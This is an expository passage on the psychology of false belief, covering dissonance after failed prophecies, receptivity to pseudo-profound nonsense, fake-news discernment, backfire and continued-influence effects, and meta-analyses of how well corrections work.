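Kelly also overstates his case when he writes that every major claim in the book is false. He accepts that members acted on the new message for several days. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and his argument that they abandoned the prophecy rests largely on their later silence about it. They and Martin also kept believing in messages from space. Even the two statements to the magazine are ambiguous, because a person can avoid concluding that they were wrong by deciding that the rescue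 was never going to be physical. Festinger could have counted that as reducing dissonance, though it is very different from redoubled faith.

Other failed prophecies give the book little support. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. None found that a failed prophecy led to more recruiting, and among the Witnesses it led to less. Some scholars of religion have concluded that groups often survive such failures, but Kelly objects that their examples come mostly from groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them, and that several of the supposed survivors had fallen apart.

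### Believers who read evidence against their faith

The most direct evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers show believers that they may be wrong. In the best-known one, published in 1975, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave 50 girls from a Presbyterian youth programme in New Jersey an invented article with strong evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Christians who accepted the article as true afterwards expressed *more* belief in his divinity. Batson argued that they could hardly be processing the information rationally, and that their response looked like self-justification.

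If sound, the result is a striking case of the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it contradicts, but the evidence for it is weak. It depends on those of the 50 girls who both believed in Jesus's divinity and accepted the article. Batson couldn't randomly assign girls to find the article convincing, so this group may have differed from the rest in other ways. He also relied on what the girls said they believed, and a girl in a church programme who has just read an attack on her religion may give a stronger answer out of loyalty. Supporters of the death penalty in the 1979 experiment may similarly have used their ratings to protest.

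The Harmon-Joneses describe no other experiment in which belief grew stronger in their 2026 defence of the theory. They cite experiments by Burris and colleagues (1997) and by themselves and a colleague (2020) as evidence that people also respond to such threats in other ways, such as dwelling on an opponent's wrongdoing. These responses may be real, but they make the theory harder to test. If strengthening one's faith, changing the subject and quietly changing one's mind all count as reducing dissonance, none of them is very good evidence for the theory.

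Guess and Coppock's experiments are much stronger than Batson's. They randomly assigned thousands of people to read different evidence, and nearly all the estimated effects were in the direction of that evidence. But the experiments were about policies such as the minimum wage, which few people have organised their lives around. Dissonance could still matter for someone like Laughead, who had lost his job over his belief. Researchers can't ethically create that kind of commitment in a laboratory, and in the one famous attempt to observe it from the inside, the observers helped sustain the belief.

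## Bullshit receptivity and belief in false claims

Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and dissonance mainly concern beliefs people already hold. But people also accept false claims about matters they have never thought about and have no stake in. Some psychologists think a general lack of scepticism explains much of this. They measure it by asking people how profound they find sentences a computer has assembled at random.

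### Lying and bullshitting

The technical sense of "bullshit" comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to his book *On Bullshit* (2005), a liar thinks he knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter wants to impress or persuade and doesn't care whether what he says is true. A wine merchant who calls a bottle Italian when he knows it is Spanish is lying. If he doesn't know where it comes from and calls it Italian because Italian wine sells, he is bullshitting, even if the wine turns out to be Italian.

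A customer who knows the merchant is bullshitting should ignore his claim that the wine is Italian, because it is no evidence either way. If the customer knows the merchant is lying, he should become less confident that the wine is Italian, because a liar is more likely to make a claim if it is false.

Frankfurt's definition depends on the speaker's attitude. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) also draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose definition depends on the statement itself, which is bullshit if nobody could make it clear. A made-up story about a politician's arrest is clear, so it isn't bullshit by Cohen's test. It might be by Frankfurt's test if the writer only wanted clicks, but if the writer knew the story was false and wanted people to believe it, it was a lie. Psychologists in this field mostly use sentences that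 are bullshit in both senses, and ask whether people who find them profound also believe clear falsehoods.

### A scale made of random sentences

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took ten sentences from two websites. One site randomly combines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a doctor and bestselling author of books such as *Quantum Healing*. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words. Both produce grammatical sentences like "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Participants read that the sentences came from "relevant websites" and were asked to think for a moment about what each might mean. They then rated each one from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and a person's average rating is their bullshit receptivity.

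The 279 Canadian students in the first study gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than a quarter averaged above 3. The more receptive students had lower scores on a vocabulary test (a correlation of −.37) and on the Cognitive Reflection Test (−.33), and they were more religious (.27). They were also more likely to say that sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" could be literally true (.31).

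In a second study, 187 Americans also rated ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness. People found the tweets a little more profound than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), but the two sets of ratings correlated at .88. The scale therefore seems to measure a reaction to a style of writing that real authors use, not just to computer-generated text.

A high score could mean that someone fails to notice that the sentences are meaningless, or just that they call everything profound. The headline task has the same problem, so it needs true headlines as well as false ones. For meaningful sentences, Pennycook and colleagues used motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Bullshit sensitivity is a person's average rating of these quotations minus their average rating of the random sentences, and it corresponds to discernment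 between true and false news.

They first tried this with 114 people, who also rated mundane statements like "Newborn babies require constant attention". Most people found these not at all profound, but 22 gave them unusually high ratings. These 22 also rated the nonsense higher than other people did and did worse on a set of reasoning problems, so the scale partly measures indiscriminate enthusiasm. But that doesn't fully explain the results. People who did better on the reasoning problems tended to rate nonsense lower (r = −.33) but did not clearly rate aphorisms lower (r = −.12), and they had higher sensitivity (r = .23).

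In a larger study of 232 people, the correlation between reasoning and sensitivity fell to .10, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, though it was .19 among people who didn't know who Chopra was. Belief in conspiracy theories correlated .17 with ratings of nonsense and also .17 with ratings of aphorisms, so it doesn't seem to be linked to a failure to spot nonsense in particular. Only belief in the paranormal clearly went with lower sensitivity (−.21).

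One weakness of the control is that nobody can look up whether "A wet person does not fear the rain" is profound, whereas fact-checkers can establish whether a headline is true. Someone who finds the sentence as empty as the random ones gets a low sensitivity score, even though it isn't clear that they have made a mistake.

### Why nonsense can seem deep

Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people accept things too readily. They cite a 1949 demonstration in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, what he said were personal profiles. Every profile consisted of the same 13 vague statements, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you", which Forer had copied from an astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of the statements.

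Other people may be willing to doubt claims but not notice when one calls for doubt. Readers who can't understand a vague sentence may blame themselves or, as the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber put it, "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Analytic thinking should help, because someone who stops to ask what "unparalleled abstract beauty" is, and how a hidden meaning could transform it, soon finds there is no answer.

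Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding meaning in the clouds*, propose another explanation, that some people see patterns where there are none. They showed 201 Americans series of ten random coin flips and asked how random or predetermined each series was. People who thought the flips looked predetermined also gave higher ratings to nonsense (.35) and to aphorisms (.17). In a second experiment, people who saw patterns in chaotic artworks were more receptive to nonsense (.30), while people who saw patterns in structured ones were less receptive (−.23). Differences in analytic thinking didn't account for the link.

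A more charitable explanation for high ratings is that people assume a psychologist wouldn't give them gibberish. In daily life, people are nearly always right to assume that a speaker means something. Pennycook and colleagues accept that this assumption could raise the ratings, and they mention evidence that people rate poems more highly when they think a prestigious poet wrote them. Some people with high scores may therefore just be trusting. Listeners should still adjust their beliefs a little when they only partly trust a source, so giving a strange sentence some credit isn't always irrational.

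### Other samples and other kinds of nonsense

The main correlations have held up in later work. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* (Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues) pooled 46 experiments with more than 13,600 participants (Dolan, 2025, *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*). People more receptive to bullshit had more faith in their intuition and were more likely to hold religious, paranormal and conspiracy beliefs. They scored lower on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and arithmetic, and the link was strongest for cognitive reflection. One of the most robust findings was that people who rate nonsense highly also rate aphorisms highly, so the tendency to find everything profound is not confined to the original samples.

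Evans and colleagues built a version of the scale for science. They replaced the main words in real physical laws with random ones from a physics glossary, producing phrases such as "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful each sentence was, rather than how profound. In three studies with 1,948 Americans, people who believed more of these sentences also tended to find the New Age sentences in the original scale more profound. Evans and colleagues also cite a scale by Čavojová and colleagues that uses empty statements about health, relationships, economics and politics. Its scores correlated at about .60 with those on the original scale. People therefore seem to be fairly consistent across subjects in how receptive they are to bullshit.

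They aren't completely consistent, though. The belief that science is the best source of knowledge was correlated with receptivity to both kinds of nonsense, but more strongly with the scientific kind. Among people who knew more science, receptivity to one kind predicted receptivity to the other less well. Evans and colleagues had expected this, because knowledge of a subject should help someone recognise nonsense about it.

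The science scale also shows how hard it is to call a high score a mistake. In the first two studies, the nonsense appeared alongside genuine laws, including a statement of the second law of thermodynamics that most people would find just as baffling. A reader who knows no physics and trusts physicists can't tell the two apart, so "somewhat truthful" is a sensible answer to both. Such readers give the nonsense a high rating because they lack knowledge, not because they are careless, and a lesson in critical thinking wouldn't teach them the physics.

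### From random sentences to false headlines

False news headlines are specific and understandable, unlike random New Age sentences. In *Who falls for fake news?*, Pennycook and Rand ran three online studies, with a total of 1,606 Americans, to test whether the same people fall for both.

The 402 participants in the first study rated how accurate six false headlines were, which looked like Facebook posts, and how profound the ten random sentences were. They also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and a test of overclaiming, which means claiming to know things one can't know. The overclaiming test listed 30 historical names, events and scientific topics, six of them made up. On average, people claimed to have heard of 77% of the real items and 38% of the invented ones.

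All four measures correlated with one another. Pennycook and Rand used factor analysis to check whether a single underlying trait could account for these correlations, and found one factor. Each measure's loading (its correlation with the factor) was substantial: .67 for overclaiming, .58 for belief in false headlines, −.55 for the CRT and .51 for bullshit receptivity. Pennycook and Rand suggest that the factor is "reflexive open-mindedness", a tendency to accept claims without stopping to question them. Reflective open-mindedness is almost the opposite, and means thinking a claim over and looking for reasons to doubt it.

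According to the paper, the factor explained 95% of the variance, but that figure covers only the variance that the four measures share. The factor accounts for about a third of the total variance, which is the average of the squared loadings. If the factor is all that connects the measures, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. For receptivity and belief in false headlines, that is .58 × .51, or about .30.

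With only false headlines, Pennycook and Rand couldn't tell whether receptive people were bad at recognising false news or believed all news, so they added true headlines and aphorisms in the other two studies. One had 402 new participants, and the other reanalysed data from about 800 people in an experiment from "Lazy, not biased". The next table shows the correlations when the researchers counted each headline as either believed or not believed.

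| | Believing false headlines | Believing true headlines | Telling true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of nonsense, 402 people | .21 | .06 | −.13 |
| Ratings of aphorisms, 402 people | .24 | .08 | −.13 |
| Ratings of nonsense, about 800 people | .23 | .09 | −.12 |
| Ratings of aphorisms, about 800 people | .16 | .16 | −.01 |

In both studies, people who were impressed by nonsense believed more false headlines but hardly any more true ones. In the larger study, people who liked aphorisms were more likely to believe both kinds of headline equally, so liking aphorisms did not predict who could tell them apart. This fits the idea that the nonsense scale measures a specific weakness. The smaller study supports this less clearly, because people who liked aphorisms were just as prone to believe false headlines as people who liked nonsense. When the researchers considered both ratings together,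 using the full accuracy scale, nonsense was a slightly better predictor (.14 against .10).

These relationships are modest. In the larger study, someone more receptive than about 84% of participants would be expected to rate false headlines only about a tenth of a point higher than average on the four-point accuracy scale. Pennycook called the work "a preliminary look into the issue" in a comment quoted in PsyPost's *New findings about why some people fall for fake news*.

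Pennycook and Rand also hid each headline's source from half of the participants in the smaller study. High scorers on the CRT were still better at telling true headlines from false ones, so they weren't just checking where a story came from.

### Poor judgement or a low bar

In Pennycook and Rand's studies, people who were more receptive to bullshit believed more false headlines but barely more true ones. In signal detection terms, this suggests that they had both a low acceptance threshold and lower truth sensitivity, meaning they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The name "reflexive open-mindedness" suggests only the low threshold, which on its own would have led them to believe more headlines of both kinds.

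Hubeny and colleagues measured the threshold, truth sensitivity and myside bias. They expected receptive people to have a low threshold, because earlier research using signal detection theory had connected receptivity with the threshold and not with truth sensitivity. They gave the ten random sentences to the 274 Americans who judged 80 political headlines. They gave the same sentences to 222 other people, 190 of them British, who judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines, half of them true. They had recruited equal numbers of people who liked and disliked the vaccines, to measure myside bias in this group too.

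| Correlation of bullshit receptivity with | Political headlines | Vaccine statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting false claims | .29 | .24 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | −.25 | −.22 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −.14 | −.07 |
| Myside bias | −.25 | −.02 |

In both studies, people who were more receptive to bullshit accepted more false claims and were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The link between receptivity and a lower threshold for accepting claims was weak for politics, slightly weaker when the researchers controlled for party (−.12), and not statistically significant for vaccines. Difficulty telling true from false therefore seems to matter more than a general readiness to accept claims.

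The formulas for d′ and c show how these effects combine. A participant in the political study with average truth sensitivity and an average threshold would accept about 26% of the false headlines and 45% of the true ones. Someone one standard deviation more receptive would be expected to have a d′ 0.12 lower and a c 0.07 lower. They would accept about 31% of the false headlines, which is about two more of the 40, and 46% of the true ones. Their lower threshold makes them accept more headlines of both kinds, and their lower sensitivity makes them accept more false headlines and fewer true ones. The two effects therefore add up for false headlines and nearly cancel out for true ones, which is the same pattern that Pennycook and Rand found.

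For the vaccine statements, the same calculation gives a rise in belief from 23% to 25% for false claims and a fall from 68% to 65% for true ones. Highly receptive people were therefore slightly less likely than average to believe true claims about vaccines, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they are too open to new claims.

Hubeny and colleagues also tested whether receptivity predicts truth sensitivity apart from what it shares with other measures. Truth sensitivity was higher in people who did well on the CRT and on the questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, and lower in people who tended to believe in conspiracies. The researchers used a statistical model to split these three measures and receptivity into a part that all four share and a part specific to each. The shared part predicted truth sensitivity in both studies, but the part specific to receptivity didn't predict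 it in either. They call the shared part *reflective* open-mindedness, and receptive people have less of it. On this account, asking people to rate nonsense is one of several rough ways to measure how carefully they think.

Inattentive participants could produce some of the same results. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading would accept about half of the false headlines, well above the average, and would show no truth sensitivity and no myside bias. Their ratings of the random sentences would average about 3, also above the actual average of 2.6. A few such people could create a correlation between receptivity and all three measures. Hubeny and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which removed 21 people from the political study and 72 from the vaccine study, but a single check at the end of a half-hour survey won't catch everyone. Pennycook and colleagues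 kept the 35% of their students who failed a similar check, after finding that the results were much the same without them.

### Gullibility and partisanship

Receptive people don't mostly believe falsehoods that favour their own side. We would expect them to if they believed falsehoods because they wanted to. In Pennycook and Rand's largest study, receptivity correlated .17 with believing false headlines that suited a person's politics and .23 with believing false headlines that didn't. Hubeny and colleagues found that more receptive people had less myside bias about politics. Receptivity was unrelated to myside bias about vaccines until the researchers controlled for people's attitude to the vaccines, which revealed a small negative relationship (−.15). They hadn't planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight.

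Ruth, the invented Democrat, has the other problem, a strong myside bias, but she might still find the random sentences ridiculous. In terms of Bayes' rule, a gullible person treats a worthless statement as evidence, while a partisan can dismiss a statement that is evidence. One person can do both. The correlations only mean that knowing how someone rates nonsense doesn't help much in guessing whether they are also a partisan.

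In Hubeny and colleagues' studies, low truth sensitivity, a low threshold for accepting claims and myside bias each helped to predict who would accept false claims that fit their views. Researchers understand only low truth sensitivity reasonably well. Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits, including self-esteem, narcissism, intellectual humility and the need to belong, and expected ten of them to be related to myside bias. None of the 15, not even actively open-minded thinking, was reliably related to myside bias across both studies, and none was reliably related to the threshold.

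Teaching people to notice empty language might therefore help those who can't tell good claims from bad ones. There is little reason to expect it to help Ruth, who already distinguishes them fairly well and applies a different standard to each party. Sultan and colleagues found that reflective people were, if anything, slightly more partisan, which supports this doubt.

### Cause, vocabulary and correction

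Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. People who rate nonsense highly might believe false headlines because they think uncritically, or because of something else that affects both. The best way to find out is to change one and see whether the other changes. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies that did this by getting people to reflect on and explain their reasons. This made people less receptive to the New Age sentences but had no effect on how they responded to scientific nonsense or fake news.

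If a single habit of uncritical acceptance were behind all three, weakening it should have reduced all three. The exercise may have been too mild to visibly affect beliefs about news, or explaining may work only on sentences with no meaning. Someone who tries to explain how hidden meaning transforms beauty will quickly get stuck, but they can fluently explain a made-up story about a politician's arrest without noticing that it is false. To reject that story, they need to know something about the politician or check another source.

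Vocabulary is the most obvious candidate for a common cause. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, receptivity was slightly more closely related to vocabulary scores than to CRT scores, and they note that knowing what words mean could help people see that a sentence is incoherent. People with larger vocabularies probably also read more, which would help them judge headlines. Neither Pennycook and Rand nor Hubeny and colleagues tested their participants' vocabulary, so their studies can't show whether receptivity predicts belief in false news among people with similar vocabularies.

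The samples are also narrow. Most participants in the pooled experiments were from the United States or Canada, and many took part online for pay. Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study, with mostly British participants, suggests that the link with false beliefs isn't limited to North America, but Britain is culturally similar to both countries. The random sentences imitate a style of New Age writing that may just sound strange to people who have never come across it.

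None of these researchers tested how receptive people respond to a correction, which is the largest gap for anyone who wants to change people's minds. There are good arguments for opposite predictions. If receptive people have a low threshold for accepting claims, they should accept a correction as easily as they accepted the falsehood, and perhaps the next falsehood just as easily. If their main difficulty is telling good claims from bad ones, as Hubeny and colleagues' results suggest, a sound correction may seem no more convincing than a confident denial of it. They may also not feel that they need correcting. People who are worst at spotting pseudo-profound nonsense often believe they are better at it than others, according to *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025).

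## What corrections do to beliefs

Nobody has tested how the most gullible people respond to corrections, but there is plenty of evidence about people in general. In the 2010s many journalists came to think that corrections often made false beliefs stronger, largely because of a paper by two political scientists. One of them has since argued that people read far too much into the paper.

### The backfire effect

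In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler (*When Corrections Fail*, 2010) gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush. In the speech, Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by describing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that added that, according to a CIA report, Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction at the time of the invasion and no programme to make them.

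Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who saw this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't see it. Among everyone else, the correction reduced agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue hard enough against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with.

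There were so few conservatives that the difference would have disappeared if four or five students had answered differently. The question was also odd, because students had to say whether Iraq had weapons that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy" just before American troops arrived. A conservative who had just learned that there were no stockpiles might accept that part of the correction and still find this statement more attractive than before, because it reconciles the report with Bush's case for war.

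Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006, in a new study with 197 students and a simpler question that didn't mention hiding the weapons. This time the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. The researchers thought this might be because of the new wording, or because conservatives cared less about the weapons once the Bush administration had stopped relying on them to justify the war. But in the same study, a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire. Without the correction, 36% of conservatives agreed with the claim, and with it, 67% did. A third correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, reduced belief among moderates and conservatives and had no clear effect on liberals.

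In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They showed participants misleading statements by politicians from both parties, with or without a correction, and didn't find a backfire effect on any issue. Liberals moved significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to figures quoted in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Testing three groups on 52 issues gave 156 chances to find a backfire. If the corrections had no effect, about four backfires should have appeared by luck at the usual threshold for significance.

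Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to test a correction of a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". This fits Guess and Coppock's experiments, in which people on opposite sides mostly changed their views in the same direction. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) notes that many reported backfires failed to replicate.

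### The warehouse fire

A more common problem is that people accept a correction but keep reasoning as though they had never read it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The best-known demonstration uses a story about a fire, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used in two experiments reported in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) and again in a 1994 article.

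In one experiment, students read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. An early message said that the fire had started with a short circuit in a closet, and another said that the police had reports of oil paint and gas cylinders there. Firefighters then described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, some students read that the closet had actually been empty. Later, all the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

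In one experiment, 81 students read four versions of the story. The table gives the average number of answers in which they reasoned as if carelessly stored paint and gas were involved, and how often they directly mentioned these materials.

| What students read | Answers that fit the paint and gas | Direct mentions of them |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
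| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "empty", then signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Closet always empty, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The simple correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it when asked. The correction worked much better when the next message said that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

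The effect is probably smaller than it first seemed. In an experiment from the 1994 article, students who had read the false report and its correction differed from students who had never read the report by 1.52 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers and found a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

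Laurent and colleagues asked people six questions and had them divide ten points among four possible answers to each. People who had never read about the paint gave it 15.8 of the 60 points, close to the 15 it would have received if they had spread their points evenly. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave it 21.7.

### A gap in the story, or a failure to remember

Johnson and Seifert think people want a coherent account of events. Paint and gas cylinders explain why a fire in a stationery warehouse would produce explosions and toxic fumes. If the closet was empty, nothing explains them, so people fall back on their original explanation, whereas arson gives them another one.

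Their other experiment, with 61 students, supports this. In one version of the story, the paint and gas were goods on sale in a shop across the street. Four-fifths of the students who read that version remembered the paint and gas, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted them, compared with 3.40 among students who had read that the paint and gas were in the closet and then that they weren't. Having the paint in mind is evidently not enough to produce such answers unless it also explains something.

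*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* found that telling people how the mistake arose doesn't make a correction work better. Johnson and Seifert's account would predict this, because knowing why the police were wrong about the closet doesn't explain the explosions.

The other explanation is that people store both the false claim and the correction in memory, but a question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes some effort. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the two explanations as competitors.

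The memory account could still be right even though 95% of students recalled the simple correction. The researchers had asked them whether they had noticed any corrections, which is much easier than thinking of one unprompted while answering a question about something else. The arson group's results are harder to explain by memory. Only 75% of that group recalled the correction, yet they relied on the false claim much less. With about 20 students in each group, the difference in recall may be chance, but better memory for the correction can't be the reason the arson group did well.

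However, the arson group still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read about them. They had no gap left to fill, so they probably recalled the paint without recalling the correction. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024) treats the two explanations as complementary, which fits these results better than either explanation alone.

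Some continued influence may also be reasonable. The police contradicted themselves within a few hours, and a reader who only partly trusts their second statement should keep some belief in the first.

In practice, a correction should offer another cause wherever there is one. Suppose the man taking the cold supplement had far fewer colds in the year he started. A trial showing that it doesn't work leaves him with no explanation for his good year. He may find the trial easier to accept if someone points out that his youngest child left nursery that spring.

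### Repeating a myth to correct it

Correcting a claim usually requires repeating it, and repetition makes claims more believable, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Seeing a false news headline just once makes people rate it as more accurate when they see it again, even if few people find it believable to begin with. Nyhan attributes this to people taking a feeling of familiarity as a sign of truth. That can be reasonable in daily life, since a claim heard from several independent people is somewhat more likely to be true, but seeing the same headline twice provides no more evidence than seeing it once.

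In signal detection terms, repetition makes a headline feel more plausible. Ruth, the invented Democrat, accepts 30% of false headlines. If seeing them once before raised their plausibility by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure), she would accept 37%. If she had also seen the true headlines before, she would accept more of those too, and her truth sensitivity wouldn't change. If she had seen only the false ones, she would be worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

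The evidence mostly suggests that repeating a myth in a correction helps people who already know the myth, although some have worried that it might spread the myth. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) found that belief in false headlines stayed down longest when the correction showed the false headline alongside the true one, largely because people were better at recognising later that the headline had been corrected. Repeating the myth apparently helps people connect the correction to it. Whether the myth or the fact comes first seems not to matter much, based on four experiments comparing formats in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021).

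Corrections may affect people differently if they have never heard the myth. Laurent and colleagues describe two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) in which a control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had also read the original claim. The correction may have planted the idea. Or it may have eliminated the original claim's influence in the other group, and people may tend to think of paint and gas anyway when they read about oily smoke and explosions. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in the comparison had read about the paint. Until other research does, there is a case for leaving obscure falsehoods uncorrected.

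### How quickly corrections fade

In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to refute the claim that he wasn't born in the United States, which is about as definitive a correction as one can imagine. According to Nyhan, belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012.

In experiments, the effects of corrections sometimes last for weeks but often fade. Nobody can give a general rate of fading, mainly because researchers seldom measure the effects again later. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* still described the persistence of corrections as underexamined in 2026. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, however, most of the change remained at least ten days later.

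Forgetting partly explains why false beliefs return after a correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* links their return to people forgetting that they had seen a correction. The supplement user whose belief drifts from 50% back to 75% within a month may remember the advertisements better than the trial.

The other part is that supporters of false claims keep repeating them. A person may read one article about Obama's birth certificate and then hear politicians he trusts cast doubt on it for another year. Nyhan thinks these repeated messages from politicians and friendly media do much more than backfire effects to sustain false beliefs. In a 2015 poll he cites, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

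### Accepting the fact and keeping the opinion

Even a lasting correction may not change what people think of a politician or a policy. The people who learned that Trump was wrong about crime became more accurate about crime but didn't think any less of him.

Earlier studies that Nyhan and Reifler review had mixed results. In 2000, Kuklinski and colleagues found that giving people in Illinois facts about welfare had no effect on their opinions of welfare policy. Sides and Citrin found in 2007 that correcting people's overestimates of the number of immigrants did little to change their attitudes to immigration. But in another of Kuklinski's experiments, students estimated how much of the national budget went to welfare, said how much should, and then immediately learned the true figure. This changed their opinions, perhaps because it was hard to miss that the true figure conflicted with what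 they had just written. Gilens also changed people's opinions about crime and foreign aid by giving them relevant facts.

Nyhan suggests that people often accept a fact and then reduce dissonance by interpreting it to suit their views, for instance by deciding that someone else is to blame for it. A more charitable explanation is that an opinion based on several beliefs shouldn't change much when one of them turns out to be false. A voter who supports Trump because of taxes, judges and immigration has little reason to change his vote because he was wrong about the crime rate.

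Outside politics, corrections also affect beliefs more than attitudes. *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of how companies respond to false claims about them, found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations on whether people believed the company's correction, but only 0.19 on their attitudes and intentions towards the company.

### How large the effects are

Estimates of the average correction effect have fallen. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, estimated it at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, which is very large. A year later, Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy pooled 65 studies with 23,604 people and found an average correlation of .35, equivalent to about 0.75 standard deviations. PsyPost (2018) describes this effect as moderate. Walter and Murphy also found that political misinformation was harder to correct than health misinformation.

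Chan and Albarracin (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, reported that attempts to correct false claims about science were "on average, not successful". They put the average effect at 0.19, which they later revised to 0.11, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. These results don't mean that people ignore corrections about vaccines or the climate.

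Suppose a woman's belief in a myth, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 80 when she reads a misleading article and falls to 60 when she reads a correction. The correction lowered her belief by 20 points, which counts as +20. Her belief is still 20 points higher than at the start, which Chan and Albarracin counted as −20. They averaged both kinds of measurement, so a correction that undid half of the article's effect would score zero.

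Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, both objected to this. Chan and Albarracin (2025) answer in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that by "debunking" they meant removing a misconception, not just weakening it. They also point out that only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so using only those would have meant losing many results. Their average does show whether corrections undo more of a false belief than they leave behind, but most readers would take "not successful" to mean that corrections don't work. Of the 52 papers they checked, Butler and colleagues count 18 that cited the result this way, though Chan and Albarracin accept only six.

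Both sides find that corrections reduce belief in misinformation. Chan and Albarracin estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. At that size, about 65% of people who saw only the misinformation believe the claim more strongly than the average person who also saw the correction. Simmons uses a different model on the same data and gets 0.48 for the effect of corrections and 0.39 for the false belief that remains, so corrections seem to remove roughly half of the false belief. He warns against taking any of these averages too seriously, because the studies differ so much.

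The true effect may also be smaller, because researchers seem to have left unpublished some studies that found corrections ineffective. Chan and Albarracin found the opposite gap in studies of persistence, where results showing that little of the false belief remained are missing. In both cases, researchers apparently tend to publish the results they were looking for.

Corrections about science work less well on politically polarised subjects and better when they are detailed. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) also recommends giving a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. It reports that fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and that a correction's tone made no difference. Brief corrections are weaker. *The small effects of short user corrections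 on misinformation* tested short replies from other social media users on 3,000 people. In India and Brazil, the replies slightly reduced belief in the misinformation, often by too little to be statistically significant. They had no significant effect in the United Kingdom.

Conspiracy beliefs are harder to shift. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled experiments with 27,996 people, and PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* gives its average effect as 0.16. At that size, the average person who received the intervention would hold weaker conspiracy beliefs than about 56% of those who didn't. Results varied widely between studies. An earlier review of 25 studies, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), found that most interventions didn't work. A conversation,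 including one with an AI system, might have an advantage over a standard message because it can address each believer's own reasons.

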